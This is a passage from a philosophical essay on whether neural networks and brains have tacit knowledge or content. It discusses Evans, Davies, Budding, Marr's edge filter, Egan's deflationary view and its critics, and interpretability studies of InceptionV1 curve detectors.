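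It is less clear which of Stich's two marks matters more. A later post, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, examines cases where one mark is present without the other, such as a person who can consciously judge that a grammatical principle holds but is not disposed to infer anything about Chomsky from it. An image classifier has neither mark. Its units do not meet Stich's definition of "subdoxastic" either, because the classifier has no beliefs for them to cause, unless we count the beliefs of the people who read its labels.

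The philosopher Gilbert Harman would have resisted the distinction. He held that seeing involves inference from the stimulation of the retina onwards, and that a perceiver believes whatever she uses as a premise. Stich accepts that there may be inference that early in the visual system, but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. If Stich is right, we can describe a step in a network as an inference without implying that the network believes anything.

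Waights Hickman disputes that speakers' knowledge of meaning is tacit, arguing that they have rationally accessible knowledge of semantic principles as well as of particular meanings. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes instead that Evans's states have no connection with reasons and are not knowledge of any kind. If Waights Hickman is right, human speakers are a poor example of reference rules without beliefs, though a machine might still have such rules.

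### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

W. V. Quine raised a more general difficulty in 1970 in response to Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Behaviour can fit a rule without the rule guiding it. For instance, a cyclist keeping her balance moves in ways that fit equations of mechanics she may never have learnt. Many sets of rules fit what a speaker does, and if she cannot state any of them, it is hard to see what could make one of them the set she follows.

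Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes the same problem for a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour may fit the rules "pointy ears, so cat" and "floppy ears, so dog" just as well as it fits the rules "slitted pupils, so cat" and "round pupils, so dog". A picture of an animal with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate the two sets of rules, because the ear rules classify it as a dog and the pupil rules as a cat. But Budding points out that we would then only have a better description of the network's behaviour, and would still not know what inside the network produces it. In Evans's case, no new example could separate the theories, because they agree on every sentence in the language.

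Davies replies, and Budding follows him, that we should look for a shared cause. When several inputs and outputs share a pattern, as all the sentences containing *a* do, we can ask whether one component of the system helps to produce all of those outputs. If it does, Davies calls the process *causally systematic* with respect to that pattern. This is his main requirement for tacit knowledge. He also requires that the inputs and outputs have meanings of some kind, and that the inputs share a physical property that engages the shared component. Two systems that behave identically can differ in these respects, and we can find out by interfering with them. Changing a shared component should change all the outputs that depend on it, whereas changing one entry in a memorised list should change only one.

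Davies himself found a case in which a shared cause is not enough. A speaker has memorised the hundred meanings, and her brain stores them in a ten-by-ten grid of cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. If a supply fails, a whole row or column of cells may die, and she loses exactly the sentences that contain one word. This pattern of loss fits the compositional theory, even though she has only memorised a list. Davies explains that the nutrient supply is not sensitive to the information in the cells. He considers revision the better test because new information about one sentence should spread to others. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the doubt that, without an account of what makes a causal process informational, someone could invent a similar story about revision.

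The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the function a system computes (level 1) from the algorithm it uses (level 2) and the hardware that runs the algorithm (level 3). In *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, Peacocke (1986) added a "level 1.5", which specifies the information the algorithm draws on. The theories of Evans's language all describe the same function, from sentences to truth conditions, but they differ at level 1.5 because only some of them include the information that the name *a* refers to John. None of them specifies whether the speaker looks up the name before the predicate, which is a question about the algorithm. A level 1.5 description therefore explains more than a list of outputs and less than a complete account of the mechanism. But it describes information, and in the nutrient example the connection between causes and information was missing.

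### Budding's case for language models

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations, in which patterns across many units stand for things, could not have tacit knowledge. In such a network the pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs may share no single property that engages the same component every time. A language model converts words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding replies to Davies that this similarity can substitute for an identical shared property if it leads the model to process the inputs in the same way.

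Whether it does so is an empirical question. As evidence, Budding cites experiments by Meng and colleagues in which a change to one layer made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts alone, as we would expect if it had affected a shared component. This is better evidence than a pattern of loss would be, because the new fact that Meng and colleagues put in appeared in answers to several differently worded prompts, which is close to Davies's test of revision.

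Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits at the location Meng and colleagues' method had identified, so the method may not reliably locate the shared component. The model could also store one fact across several layers. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes an older way to interpret such imperfect results, which it presents as the standard view among neural network researchers. On that view, a theory stated in rules describes an idealised part of what a network does, but embodying those rules is not what makes the network behave that way. Budding's evidence counts against this view only to the extent that one component is responsible for the whole family of answers.

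### A test with three colours and three shapes

We can construct a test on an image classifier by replacing names and predicates with colours and shapes, though neither Evans nor Davies proposed one. Suppose a network labels pictures that each show one red, green or blue square, circle or triangle. It has nine labels, from "red square" to "blue triangle". A list theory of the labels has nine axioms, and a compositional theory has seven: three for colour words, three for shape words and one for combining them.

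The first example is a network with six units between the picture and the labels, one for each of three colours and three shapes. Each unit has an activation of 1 when its colour or shape is present and 0 otherwise. Each label's score is the sum of the activations of its colour unit and its shape unit, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. A red square gives "red square" a score of 2. The other two red labels and the other two square labels score 1, and the remaining four score 0. If we ablate the red unit by fixing its activation at 0, "red square" drops to 1 and ties with "green square" and "blue square". The scores still identify the shape but no longer the colour. The same happens with red circles and triangles, while green and blue figures still get the right labels.

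Another network could have nine units, one for each combination of colour and shape, each connected to its own label. Before any ablation, it gives the same nine answers as the six-unit network. Ablating its unit for red squares disturbs only one of the nine labels.

So far the test gives the results we would expect from Evans's argument, but Davies's nutrients have a counterpart here. Suppose a third network also has nine units for the nine combinations, but the outputs of its three red units pass through a shared multiplier before they reach the labels. Green and blue have their own multipliers, and all three multipliers are always 1, whatever the picture. Setting the red multiplier to 0 disturbs all three red labels together, even though the network has memorised each combination separately.

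We can distinguish this network from the one with colour units by trying to exchange colours inside each while the picture stays the same. If we show the six-unit network a green square, then set its green unit to 0 and its red unit to 1, "red square" gets the highest score, 2. The same exchange works for a green circle or triangle. In the network with multipliers, setting the green multiplier to 0 and raising the red one produces no label, because the red units have an activation of 0 for a green square and stay at 0 whatever the multiplier.

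| Network | One component switched off | Green exchanged for red on a green square |
|---|---|---|
| Six units, for colours and shapes | Three red labels fail | "red square" |
| Nine units, for combinations | One label fails | No colour component to exchange |
| Nine units with colour multipliers | Three red labels fail | No label wins |

If an ablation failed to disturb three labels, that result would also be hard to interpret. If two red units each contributed 0.5, ablating one would reduce the score for "red square" from 2 to 1.5. That score would still be higher than those of the other labels, so the ablation would seem to have no effect. Wright had already said that there is no reason in advance to expect a brain to have one physical state for each axiom. Trained vision networks seldom separate their components as neatly as these imaginary ones do, so researchers might have to ablate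 or exchange a pattern across many units.

We can also test how such a network learns by training it on the three red figures and the three squares. These make five combinations, because the red square belongs to both groups, and they include every colour and every shape. If the network then labels the other four combinations correctly, it has probably not just memorised a list.

### Whether the rules are free of content

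None of these explanations requires the speaker to believe the axioms, but the compositional theory still has content. The axiom "a refers to John" specifies what a word is about, and together with the other axioms it determines what would make Fa true or false. Evans removed beliefs from only one part of the explanation. In his account, understanding a name is still a disposition to judge certain sentences true under certain conditions, so the non-belief states are identified partly by the judgements they produce.

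Wright asks why we need axioms about reference. We could keep the list theory and add a causal hypothesis, for example that a single brain state helps to produce the speaker's response to every sentence containing *a*. This would predict the same patterns of learning and loss without mentioning reference. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports a reply by the philosopher Alexander Miller, that a theory whose success depends on whether it yields the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms state. The reply is plausible for speakers, because they understand whole sentences and the theory is meant to explain how.

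Wright's question is harder to answer for the six-unit network. We can describe everything that happened in the test, including the exchange of green for red, in terms of the network's activations and scores. The network doesn't understand its labels, which get their meanings from English, as the classifier's "dog" did. If we say that the red unit makes the network apply "red" to red things, we are relying on the reference "red" already has in English, and the test shows only which component the network's use of the word depends on.

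Evans's axioms give the reference of *words*. The speaker's internal state is her tacit knowledge that the name a refers to John, and the state itself does not refer to him. By analogy, the red unit would carry the network's tacit knowledge that the label "red" applies to red things, but it would not follow that the unit itself refers to red. Davies's account does not show that it does either, because he requires meanings only for the inputs and outputs, and Budding follows him in allowing that the shared component may have no meaning. To give the unit its own reference rule, we would have to treat its activation as a word in an internal language and explain how it got its meaning. That rule would still be more modest than the fundamental reference rules in Peacocke's theory of concepts, which are supposed to explain what a thinker has reason to judge.

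Such an explanation would have to settle what the red unit refers to. Suppose a white square under red light produces the same pixels as a red square under white light. The red unit becomes active, and the network answers "red square". If the unit refers to red surfaces, its activation is an error, because no red surface is there, but if it refers to red light reaching the camera, its activation is correct. In training pictures taken only under white light, red surfaces and red light always occur together, so neither the training nor any of the ablations above favours one reference over the other.

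Stich would expect the answer about the unit to depend on our purpose in asking. On his view, to say that a state represents that p is to say that it resembles the belief that p in some interesting respect, such as its usual causes or its effects. The resemblance comes in degrees, and our purpose determines how much we require. By this standard, the red unit represents to some small degree that there is something red in front of the camera, since red things usually activate it and it affects the network's output. We can then speak of content without a believer, though beliefs remain the standard of comparison. A researcher with a different purpose could reasonably decline to speak of content at all.

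Wright prefers a different approach, which he illustrates with homing pigeons. We could write a program that uses a pigeon's sensory information to guide the bird home, then find out how its nervous system carries out such a program. We would not have to treat the pigeon as having beliefs about the program. Wright admits, however, that we urgently need to clarify what it means for a system to "embody" information, and this is the point in dispute for the vision network. The network's users have given it labels with meanings that we can trace through it, but nobody has attached a word to the output of a first-layer filter, so a reference rule for that filter could not get its content from a label.

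## An edge detector and whether mathematics can replace content

Vision scientists say that certain cells and devices early in the visual system represent edges. But David Marr, in one of the best-known accounts of such a device, defined what it computes by a formula that does not mention edges. Frances Egan argues that this formula, together with some general facts about our surroundings, is enough to explain how the device helps us see. In her view, talk of edges is only a way of presenting the explanation. If she is right about the visual system, researchers may also be able to explain an image network without content.

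### Marr's three steps

Marr's procedure, part of a model of edge detection he published with Ellen Hildreth in 1980, looks for places in an image where the brightness changes sharply. It first blurs the image by replacing the brightness at each point with a weighted average of the brightness around it. The weights follow a bell curve, or Gaussian, so nearer points count for more. It then applies the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives of brightness in the horizontal and vertical directions, which measures how quickly the slope of the brightness is changing. The slope steepens and then flattens across an edge, so the Laplacian changes sign. Finally, the procedure marks the points where this happens, called zero-crossings.

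Marr wrote the first two steps as a single formula, which Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), gives as

∇²G * I(x, y).

Here I(x, y) is the brightness at the point (x, y), and * stands for convolution. G is the Gaussian, which is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²), where σ sets the amount of blur. ∇² is the Laplacian, ∂²/∂x² + ∂²/∂y².

A single row of eight pixels shows how this works. Suppose their brightness is 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, 8, 8, and the row continues in the same way at both ends. As a simple substitute for the Gaussian, add each pixel's left neighbour, twice the pixel itself and its right neighbour, and divide by 4. The fourth pixel becomes (0 + 0 + 8) / 4 = 2 and the fifth becomes (0 + 16 + 8) / 4 = 6, so the smoothed row is 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 8, 8, 8. To approximate the second derivative, take the left neighbour minus twice the pixel plus the right neighbour.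 This gives 0 − 4 + 6 = 2 for the fourth pixel and 2 − 12 + 8 = −2 for the fifth. The full result is

0, 0, 2, 2, −2, −2, 0, 0.

The sign changes between the fourth and fifth pixels, where the dark half of the row meets the light half.

Both steps only multiply and add, so one filter with the weights (1, 0, −2, 0, 1) / 4 performs them together. On a row that brightens steadily, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, it gives (0 − 4 + 4) / 4 = 0 at the middle pixel, whereas the 3×3 filter described earlier, which computes R − L, would become active. In two dimensions, the Laplacian also responds equally in every direction, so it detects edges at any angle.

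A zero-crossing can occur where the scene contains nothing of interest. One speck of brightness 8 in a dark row produces 2, 0, −4, 0, 2, which changes sign on both sides of the speck. Marr therefore compared the results of filters with different amounts of blur. Sharp changes that appear in the same place at several levels of blur usually come from a physical change in depth, surface orientation, illumination or how much light a surface reflects.

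### Egan's theory and its gloss

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), calls Marr's formula a *function-theoretic* characterisation of the filter. It explains the filter by placing it in a class of mathematical functions that people already understand. Her other main example is a model of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is at (2, 1) and a cup is at (5, 3), the difference is (3, 2), the movement required. A sailor who knew the positions of the ship and a buried treasure relative to the home port could plot a course by the same subtraction.

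On Egan's account, such a description does assign one kind of content. The filter's inputs represent numbers, and its outputs represent the function's values for those numbers. She calls this *mathematical content* and distinguishes it from *cognitive content*, which concerns things like edges, depths and the positions of cups.

In *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models* (2018), Egan lists five parts of what she calls the theory proper. Four describe the device without reference to its surroundings: the function it computes, the algorithms it uses, the structures they maintain and the processes that operate on those structures. The fifth, an "ecological component", describes how the device's states vary with things in its normal environment. For Marr's filter, this includes the fact that sharp changes in brightness at several scales usually correspond to physical boundaries.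 Egan holds that these five parts suffice to explain how the filter contributes to sight, and that saying one of its structures represents edges is shorthand for the ecological facts.

Egan calls the shorthand an *intentional gloss* and does not want to get rid of it. Noam Chomsky regards "representing an edge" as loose talk that has no scientific role. Egan agrees that it is not part of the theory, but points out that the original question was about seeing what is where. An explanation has to show that a calculation with brightness values answers that question, and describing the filter's output as an edge does this concisely.

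Egan excludes cognitive content from the theory partly because facts about the device and its surroundings don't settle which content to assign. When a frog snaps at a fly, its visual state could represent a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. A biologist studying the frog's place in its habitat may prefer "fly", while someone studying its visual mechanism may prefer "small dark moving thing". Egan also imagines a planet where light behaves differently, so that the states of a visual device that occur with edges on Earth occur with shadows there. An author writing one textbook for both planets says that the device represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers need an appendix to work out how the device helps them see. The author prefers "edge" in an Earth edition because her readers find it easier, though the device is the same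 in both editions.

Egan can still say that the device makes mistakes. In poor light, a shadow may activate a structure that normally correlates with object boundaries, and we say that the device has misrepresented the shadow as an edge. The device still computes its usual function, but in poor light that isn't enough for seeing what is there. The mistake is relative to the task of seeing, which we had in mind before we had a theory.

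### The same filter in an ear

The eight numbers in the example could also be the loudness of a sound at eight successive moments. The filter would again give 0, 0, 2, 2, −2, −2, 0, 0, and the zero-crossing would mark when the sound starts. Egan thinks it plausible that several senses contain such a device, since it only computes a smoothing function useful for many purposes.

Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, develops the point with a thought experiment adapted from Martin Davies. One creature's visual system has a component, the *visex*, that computes depth from the differences between the images in the two eyes. Another creature's auditory system has a physically identical component, the *audex*, that computes some property of sounds. If a surgeon swapped the two, nothing would change in either creature's behaviour or in its head. Egan concludes that they are the same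 computational device, although one represents depth and the other a property of sounds. The states described by a theory of vision are therefore not essentially visual. Some critics took this consequence to refute her view, but she accepts it. She argues that a theory that builds less of an organism's surroundings into its descriptions covers more cases and better shows how the same device would behave elsewhere.

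Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) extends this position from computational theories to ordinary talk of beliefs and to perception. It argues that treating a state as a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about, that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for some purpose of their own. Readers discussed these claims in a *Symposium* on the Brains Blog. Egan still holds that vehicles, the states to which people attribute content, are real. Orlandi's (2026) review, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, explains that Egan compares mathematical content to measurement. When we say that an object has a temperature of 20°C, we locate it on a numerical scale without supposing that it has a relation to the number 20 that needs explaining. Similarly, the numbers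 in Marr's formula describe how the states of the filter depend on each other.

Orlandi doubts both of Egan's main reasons for treating cognitive content as a gloss. She argues that our inability to say exactly what a frog's or toad's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that our interests decide the matter. The argument from hearing also seems to her to assume its conclusion, because it is an open question whether the auditory states would be of the *same kind* as the visual ones, much as one barometer can serve as an altimeter and another as a tyre gauge. I think she is right that the exchange alone proves little. Egan's stronger reason is that a theory that groups the visual and auditory devices together is more general, but another theory with other aims could still separate them.

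### Peacocke on what the formula leaves unexplained

In a 1994 paper that Egan quotes, Peacocke pointed out that psychologists want to know how a person comes to be in states with content, such as seeing a table's edge in a certain place. He objected that a theory like Egan's cannot explain this. A computation involving only states described without content seems to explain only the features of the person's state that are unrelated to content. Egan had suggested adding facts about the normal environment. Peacocke replied that this might explain how an organism interacts with its surroundings, but not why it is in a state that is partly defined by its relation to them. He proposed that some algorithms compute the content of one state from the contents of earlier ones.

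Egan answers that a science may describe its subject differently from the people who first asked the question. Nobody requires physics or chemistry to preserve everyday categories, and she sees no reason to treat psychology differently. She also finds it odd to demand that states with content explain other states with content, since anyone who hopes to fit the mind into the natural world should want an explanation that ends in something without content. She complains that Peacocke, in his alternative, does not spell out what a content-involving algorithm is.

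In *Computation as Involving Content*, Peacocke (1999) responded that only explanations involving content can answer certain "how" questions, support counterfactuals about content and have the generality we expect of psychological explanations. He applied these points even to Turing machines, the simple symbol-reading devices that mathematicians use to define computation, so his argument does not require the system to have a mind. He also denied that such explanations conflict with naturalism.

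A counterfactual about content might be that if the table had stood slightly further left, the viewer would have seen its edge slightly further left. Marr's formula supports a different counterfactual, that if the fourth pixel had also had a brightness of 8, the zero-crossing would have been one place further left. To get from this to the claim about the viewer, we need to know that moving the table would change the pixels in this way, and that a zero-crossing at a given place contributes to her seeing an edge there. Egan's ecological component covers the effect of moving the table. The remaining disagreement is about whether "seeing an edge there" describes something the theory must explain in those terms, or only connects the theory to the question we started with.

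Both philosophers appeal to generality, but to different generalisations. Egan's covers a filter in an eye and an identical one in an ear. An explanation in terms of content could cover two visual systems that compute *different* functions, such as Marr's filter and a set of filters for edges at particular angles, because moving the table would shift the edge that each represents. Egan could capture much of this by saying that the states of both systems vary with the positions of boundaries, but she also needs the task to say which states are mistaken.

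Peacocke's later example of the person who turns by 30 degrees suggests a possible compromise, in which the formula explains how the filter produces its output but does not show that the output lacks content.

### Whether content decides which computation it is

Tyler Burge drew the opposite conclusion to Egan's from Marr's work. His 1986 argument, as Shagrir sets it out, uses Marr's theory of how the brain combines the images from the two eyes. Points in the left image can be matched with points in the right in many ways. Marr narrows these down by assuming, among other things, that the displacement between matching points changes smoothly across most of the image. This is usually true because matter holds together in objects with fairly smooth surfaces. Burge argues that such a theory explains how the visual system arrives at *correct* representations of physical things, and that it identifies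 the system's states by what they represent. In a universe full of spiky objects, the same pattern of brain activity could therefore be a different psychological state.

Egan replies that Burge confuses how scientists discover a computation with what makes it the computation it is. Facts about smooth surfaces helped Marr find the function and help explain why computing it is useful, but the function would be the same in an environment full of spikes. Shagrir agrees with her about this case but thinks that content sometimes determines which computation a system performs, because one physical system can perform several at once.

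His example is an electronic gate with two inputs. It emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. We can read its voltages as 0s and 1s in two ways:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Above 5 volts counts as 1 | Above 2.5 volts counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| 6 and 1 | 4 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
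| 6 and 6 | 8 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The gate computes "and" with the cut-off at 5 volts and "or" with the cut-off at 2.5, and nothing inside the gate favours either reading. Shagrir argues that cognitive scientists count only the computation that underlies the task they are studying, so something outside the gate must select it. He thinks the content of the gate's states does this. If voltages below 5 go with one class of objects and voltages above 5 with another, the cut-off belongs at 5. This holds whether the classes are green and red things or round and rectangular ones, so content affects the computation only through its formal structure, meaning which objects belong together. A visex and an audex could be physically identical and still compute different functions if the relevant classes of light intensity and sound intensity divided at different voltages.

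In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir makes a similar argument against Egan's 2025 book. In his example, a gate connects touch sensors to a robot arm. If high voltages stand for pressure, the gate computes "or", because its output is high when either input is. If low voltages stand for pressure, the same gate computes "and", because its output is low only when both inputs are. Each reading explains the arm's movement in one arrangement but not the other. According to *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, the consequence for Egan is that if content is a gloss, and content decides what a system computes, then the description of the computation is partly a gloss as well.

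Two other critics, Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call Egan's realism about vehicles and her pragmatism about content "uneasy bedfellows". They argue that neuroscientists cannot identify a vehicle without first assuming what it represents. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, accepts that researchers must look for activity that varies with some feature of a stimulus, and that this relation belongs to the theory. But she says that the feature is an objective *determinant* of content and not content itself. A first guess about content can also help researchers find a vehicle without being essential to it. In the robot arm, the wiring of the sensors and the arm would then select "or" or "and", and the explanation would not need to mention what the voltages represent. Shagrir recognises that others have given answers of this type, but he doubts that connections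 close to the system are enough, since one can include them in a larger system and raise the same question about that.

### Heemskerk's face cells

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's view that content belongs in the theory only if scientists use it to identify the states they study, and only if something other than their convenience determines it. He argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition satisfies both conditions.

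Chang and Tsao took 200 faces from a database and labelled landmarks on them by hand. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance apart from shape, such as skin texture and colour. When they recorded from cells in macaques, they found that a cell's response was close to a *dot product*, a weighted sum of the 50 numbers like the one a unit in a network computes before ReLU. Cells in one region of the brain responded mostly to shape and cells in another mostly to appearance. From the responses of about 200 cells, the researchers could reconstruct the face the monkey had seen.

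To simplify, suppose two numbers describe a face, 3 for shape and 5 for appearance. A cell with the weights (1, 0) gives 3, and a cell with the weights (0, 1) gives 5. Heemskerk argues that both cells compute the same function, a dot product, so Chang and Tsao must be distinguishing them by content. He considers the objection that multiplying by (1, 0) and by (0, 1) are different functions. He replies that no mathematical principle determines the weights, and that we understand them only by knowing which features of faces the numbers describe.

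The objection is stronger than Heemskerk allows. Marr's filter and the 3×3 edge filter also compute dot products, yet Egan can easily distinguish them by their weights. Heemskerk is right that the weights alone would not explain how a monkey recognises faces, but Egan can include the connection between the numbers and the faces in the ecological component, as a determinant of content.

Heemskerk's answer to the problem of choosing a content is more promising. Many things vary with a cell's activity, including some that have nothing to do with recognising faces. He limits content to what earlier stages can detect and later stages can recover, or *decode*. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons it feeds respond to any rate above 50 as they do to 50. An experimenter could use the neuron to distinguish the colours, but the rest of the brain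 could not, so the difference is not part of what the neuron represents for the brain. This limit comes from the system, not from the reader of a textbook. Under it, the cells in the study represent a precisely defined kind of shape, and Heemskerk concedes that calling them representations of *faces* is merely a gloss. He also concedes that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers could decode, and that whether the monkey's brain does the same needs further testing.

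Heemskerk still has to show that a change of content would change the system. He imagines that faces become flat but each emits a sound in place of its shape, and that the cells respond to the sound. Either the monkey stops recognising faces, or it recognises them by a new strategy. Egan can describe both outcomes without content. In the first, the cells compute the same function but the monkey fails at the task, as in her shadow example. In the second, the weights change and so does the function.

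### A trained filter close to Marr's

None of these philosophers discusses a trained filter in an image network, so what follows extends their views. Suppose training produces a unit with the weights (0.25, 0.02, −0.52, 0.01, 0.24). On the row of eight pixels, its totals are 0, 0, 1.92, 2, −2.16, −2, 0, 0, which change sign in the same place as before. ReLU then replaces the negative totals with 0, so the unit cannot mark the crossing on its own. A second unit with the opposite weights would be active at the fifth and sixth pixels, and a later unit could respond where the first unit's activity borders the second's.

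Egan would explain the unit by saying that it approximately computes Marr's function, that sharp changes of brightness in photographs often come from physical boundaries, and that later layers use the result to label the picture. This explanation does not require a subject with beliefs, and it would hold for an identical unit in a network that classifies sounds. But the unit *exactly* computes another function, defined by its own five weights, which nobody had studied before. We could therefore describe 1.92 as a slightly wrong value of Marr's function or as the right value of the unit's own function. Training adjusted the weights to improve the labels, not to match either function. We choose Marr's because we understand it, and Egan admits that even mathematical content has a pragmatic rationale of this kind. In an exchange below *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, she asks Michael Kirchhoff,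 who denies that brains literally compute, whether his argument also applies to artificial systems. In a digital network we know the exact arithmetic, so we are only choosing how to describe it.

By Burge's argument, the units in the picture network and the sound network would be different kinds of state, despite their identical weights, because different things in the world normally cause their activity. By Peacocke's, the formula would explain each activation, but not how the network comes to register a boundary in the right place.

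Shagrir's argument applies less to the edge detector than to his electronic gate. Engineers have already settled which voltages count as which numbers, so the function from pixels to activations is not in doubt. The same problem arises, however, when a researcher describes a later unit as computing "and" or "or", because someone must decide how large an activation counts as "on".

Heemskerk would ask what the unit can detect and what later layers can decode from it. Five brightness values are not enough to tell an object's boundary from a shadow's, and after ReLU the activation is 0 for both an even surface and a bright speck at the centre. The unit could therefore represent, at most, that the middle of a small patch is darker than its surroundings. "Edge" would be a gloss for this unit, much as "face" was for the cells. Heemskerk and Egan would agree on this but disagree about whether any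 content remains once we drop the word.

Egan's mathematical description is closest to a response rule, since it does not mention edges. Unlike a response rule, it fits the unit into a family of functions we already understand and treats its inputs and outputs as representing numbers. Assigning a number to each state is formally a reference rule, and it allows for error, since a damaged device may produce the wrong value. But under this rule the unit refers only to a rate of change in an array of numbers, not to anything in the scene. Assigning numbers adds very little in a digital network, because engineers designed its physical states to encode numbers.

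The ecological component goes beyond a response rule because it mentions boundaries in the world, but it is not a reference rule for edges. It states what usually accompanies the unit's activity, and exceptions to a usual correlation need not be errors. Egan would place a reference rule that mentions edges in the gloss. A researcher who follows her can explain why the unit helps classify photographs, but any claim that it has mistaken a shadow for an edge depends on a task that people have set for the network, or on a theory that derives a standard of error from the unit's function or history.

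## Curve detectors whose rule can be read from the weights

Marr could state his edge filter in a single formula because he designed it, but InceptionV1 learned its curve detectors while being trained to classify photographs. In 2020 and 2021, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined the trained weights to find out what rule these units compute. They then wrote weights by hand to test whether the same rule would produce similar units. Their work lets us ask in detail what the word "curve" adds to a description of weights and pixels.

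### Ten units in one layer

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten units in mixed3b, the last of the network's five early layers. Each unit responds to curved lines and boundaries at a different orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels.

The researchers studied unit 379 most closely. It is active in 11% of cases, usually only weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (turned by more than 45 degrees) and unrelated images. The images that activated the unit strongly were reliably curves. But strong activations are so rare that most images he would call curves seem to activate the unit weakly or not at all, which the researchers attribute partly to labelling errors. They therefore multiplied each level of activation by its frequency, and on this measure curves and imperfect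 curves account for 55% of the unit's activity. They attribute the remaining 45%, a large share for a unit named after curves, to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit "misfire".

Curves drawn by a program provide stronger evidence, because the program can vary one property at a time. The best drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and changing the colour made little difference. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit, its activation fell and that of the unit for the next orientation rose. The ten units leave two large gaps in the range of orientations. Units that each respond to two orientations help to fill these gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that patterns across several units also act as curve detectors for the missing orientations.

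The drawings also showed that the units respond a little to straight edges in the right orientation, and to corners when one side lies along the curve's tangent. Barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

### How the weights combine lines into a curve

Olah and colleagues' overview of the first five layers of InceptionV1 describes how the network builds curve detectors from pixels. The third layer combines edge filters into line detectors, about a quarter of its units, and a few tiny curve detectors. The fourth layer, mixed3a, has early curve detectors, and the fifth, mixed3b, has the ten described above.

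The weights from an early curve unit to a later one form a five-by-five grid. When both units prefer the same orientation, Olah and colleagues found that the large positive weights lie along an arc of that orientation, and the weights around the arc are near zero or slightly negative. The later unit therefore becomes more active when the early unit is active at points along the arc. When the two units prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

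A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Let L be the total activation of line units that match the arc's tangent at three points. Let E be the total for early curve units of similar orientation at those points, and O the total for those of opposite orientation. Then

activation = max(0, L + E − O).

| Image | L | E | O | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
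| The same arc upside down | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

E is above 0 for the upside-down arc because early curve units also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees. The ten later units do not respond to the turned curve, as we would expect if they subtract O. The formula also predicts their weak response to straight lines.

The real rule is more complicated, because each five-by-five grid is the product of two successive sets of weights, and multiplying them ignores a ReLU in between. Olah and colleagues also say there are many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) criticizes a similar diagram of a car detector for not justifying the choice of connections or showing how much of the unit's response they preserve. It proposes a method that selects connections automatically and measures what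 they preserve.

### Writing the weights by hand

The hand-written version partly answers this objection. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial version of the layers leading up to the curve detectors. In InceptionV1, those layers have about 50,000 weights. The researchers set the artificial weights with a short program based on their understanding of the rule, without copying the learned weights. On drawn curves, the artificial units approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

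This shows that the rule is enough to produce units with roughly the right behaviour. The hand-written units are less robust to varied colours and textures, so the rule leaves out whatever makes the learned units more robust. We also can't infer from agreement on drawings how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the hand-written units in place of its own.

More recent work has applied the method to whole models. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a vision model in code, without training it, to predict activity in people's visual cortex. The final program performs 14 kinds of computation, including edge filters and a measure of contour curvature. New agent sessions, given only a 185-word summary, rebuilt models whose predictions correlated with the measured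 activity at 0.451, compared with 0.488 for the original. All the models used a fitted regression to map their features to the brain data. A short verbal description can therefore convey most of a model's predictive power, at least to a reader that already knows what an edge filter is.

### Which steps need the word "curve"

Most of the InceptionV1 work could be described without the word "curve", which serves there as a short name for a set of pixel patterns. The frequency of each activation, the grids of weights and the formula above are all response rules if we identify the earlier units by number. The drawings don't require the word either, since the program that makes them takes a radius and an angle and produces pixels. Mehta and colleagues describe their measure of contour curvature as tracking how fast local orientation changes across space, which we can calculate for any array of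 brightness values.

Response rules can also settle some disputes about what a unit detects. Unit 379 is a curve detector rather than a clock detector, even though many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks. Plain drawn arcs activate it too, and an analysis of which earlier units contributed to its activation pointed to the curves in the photographs.

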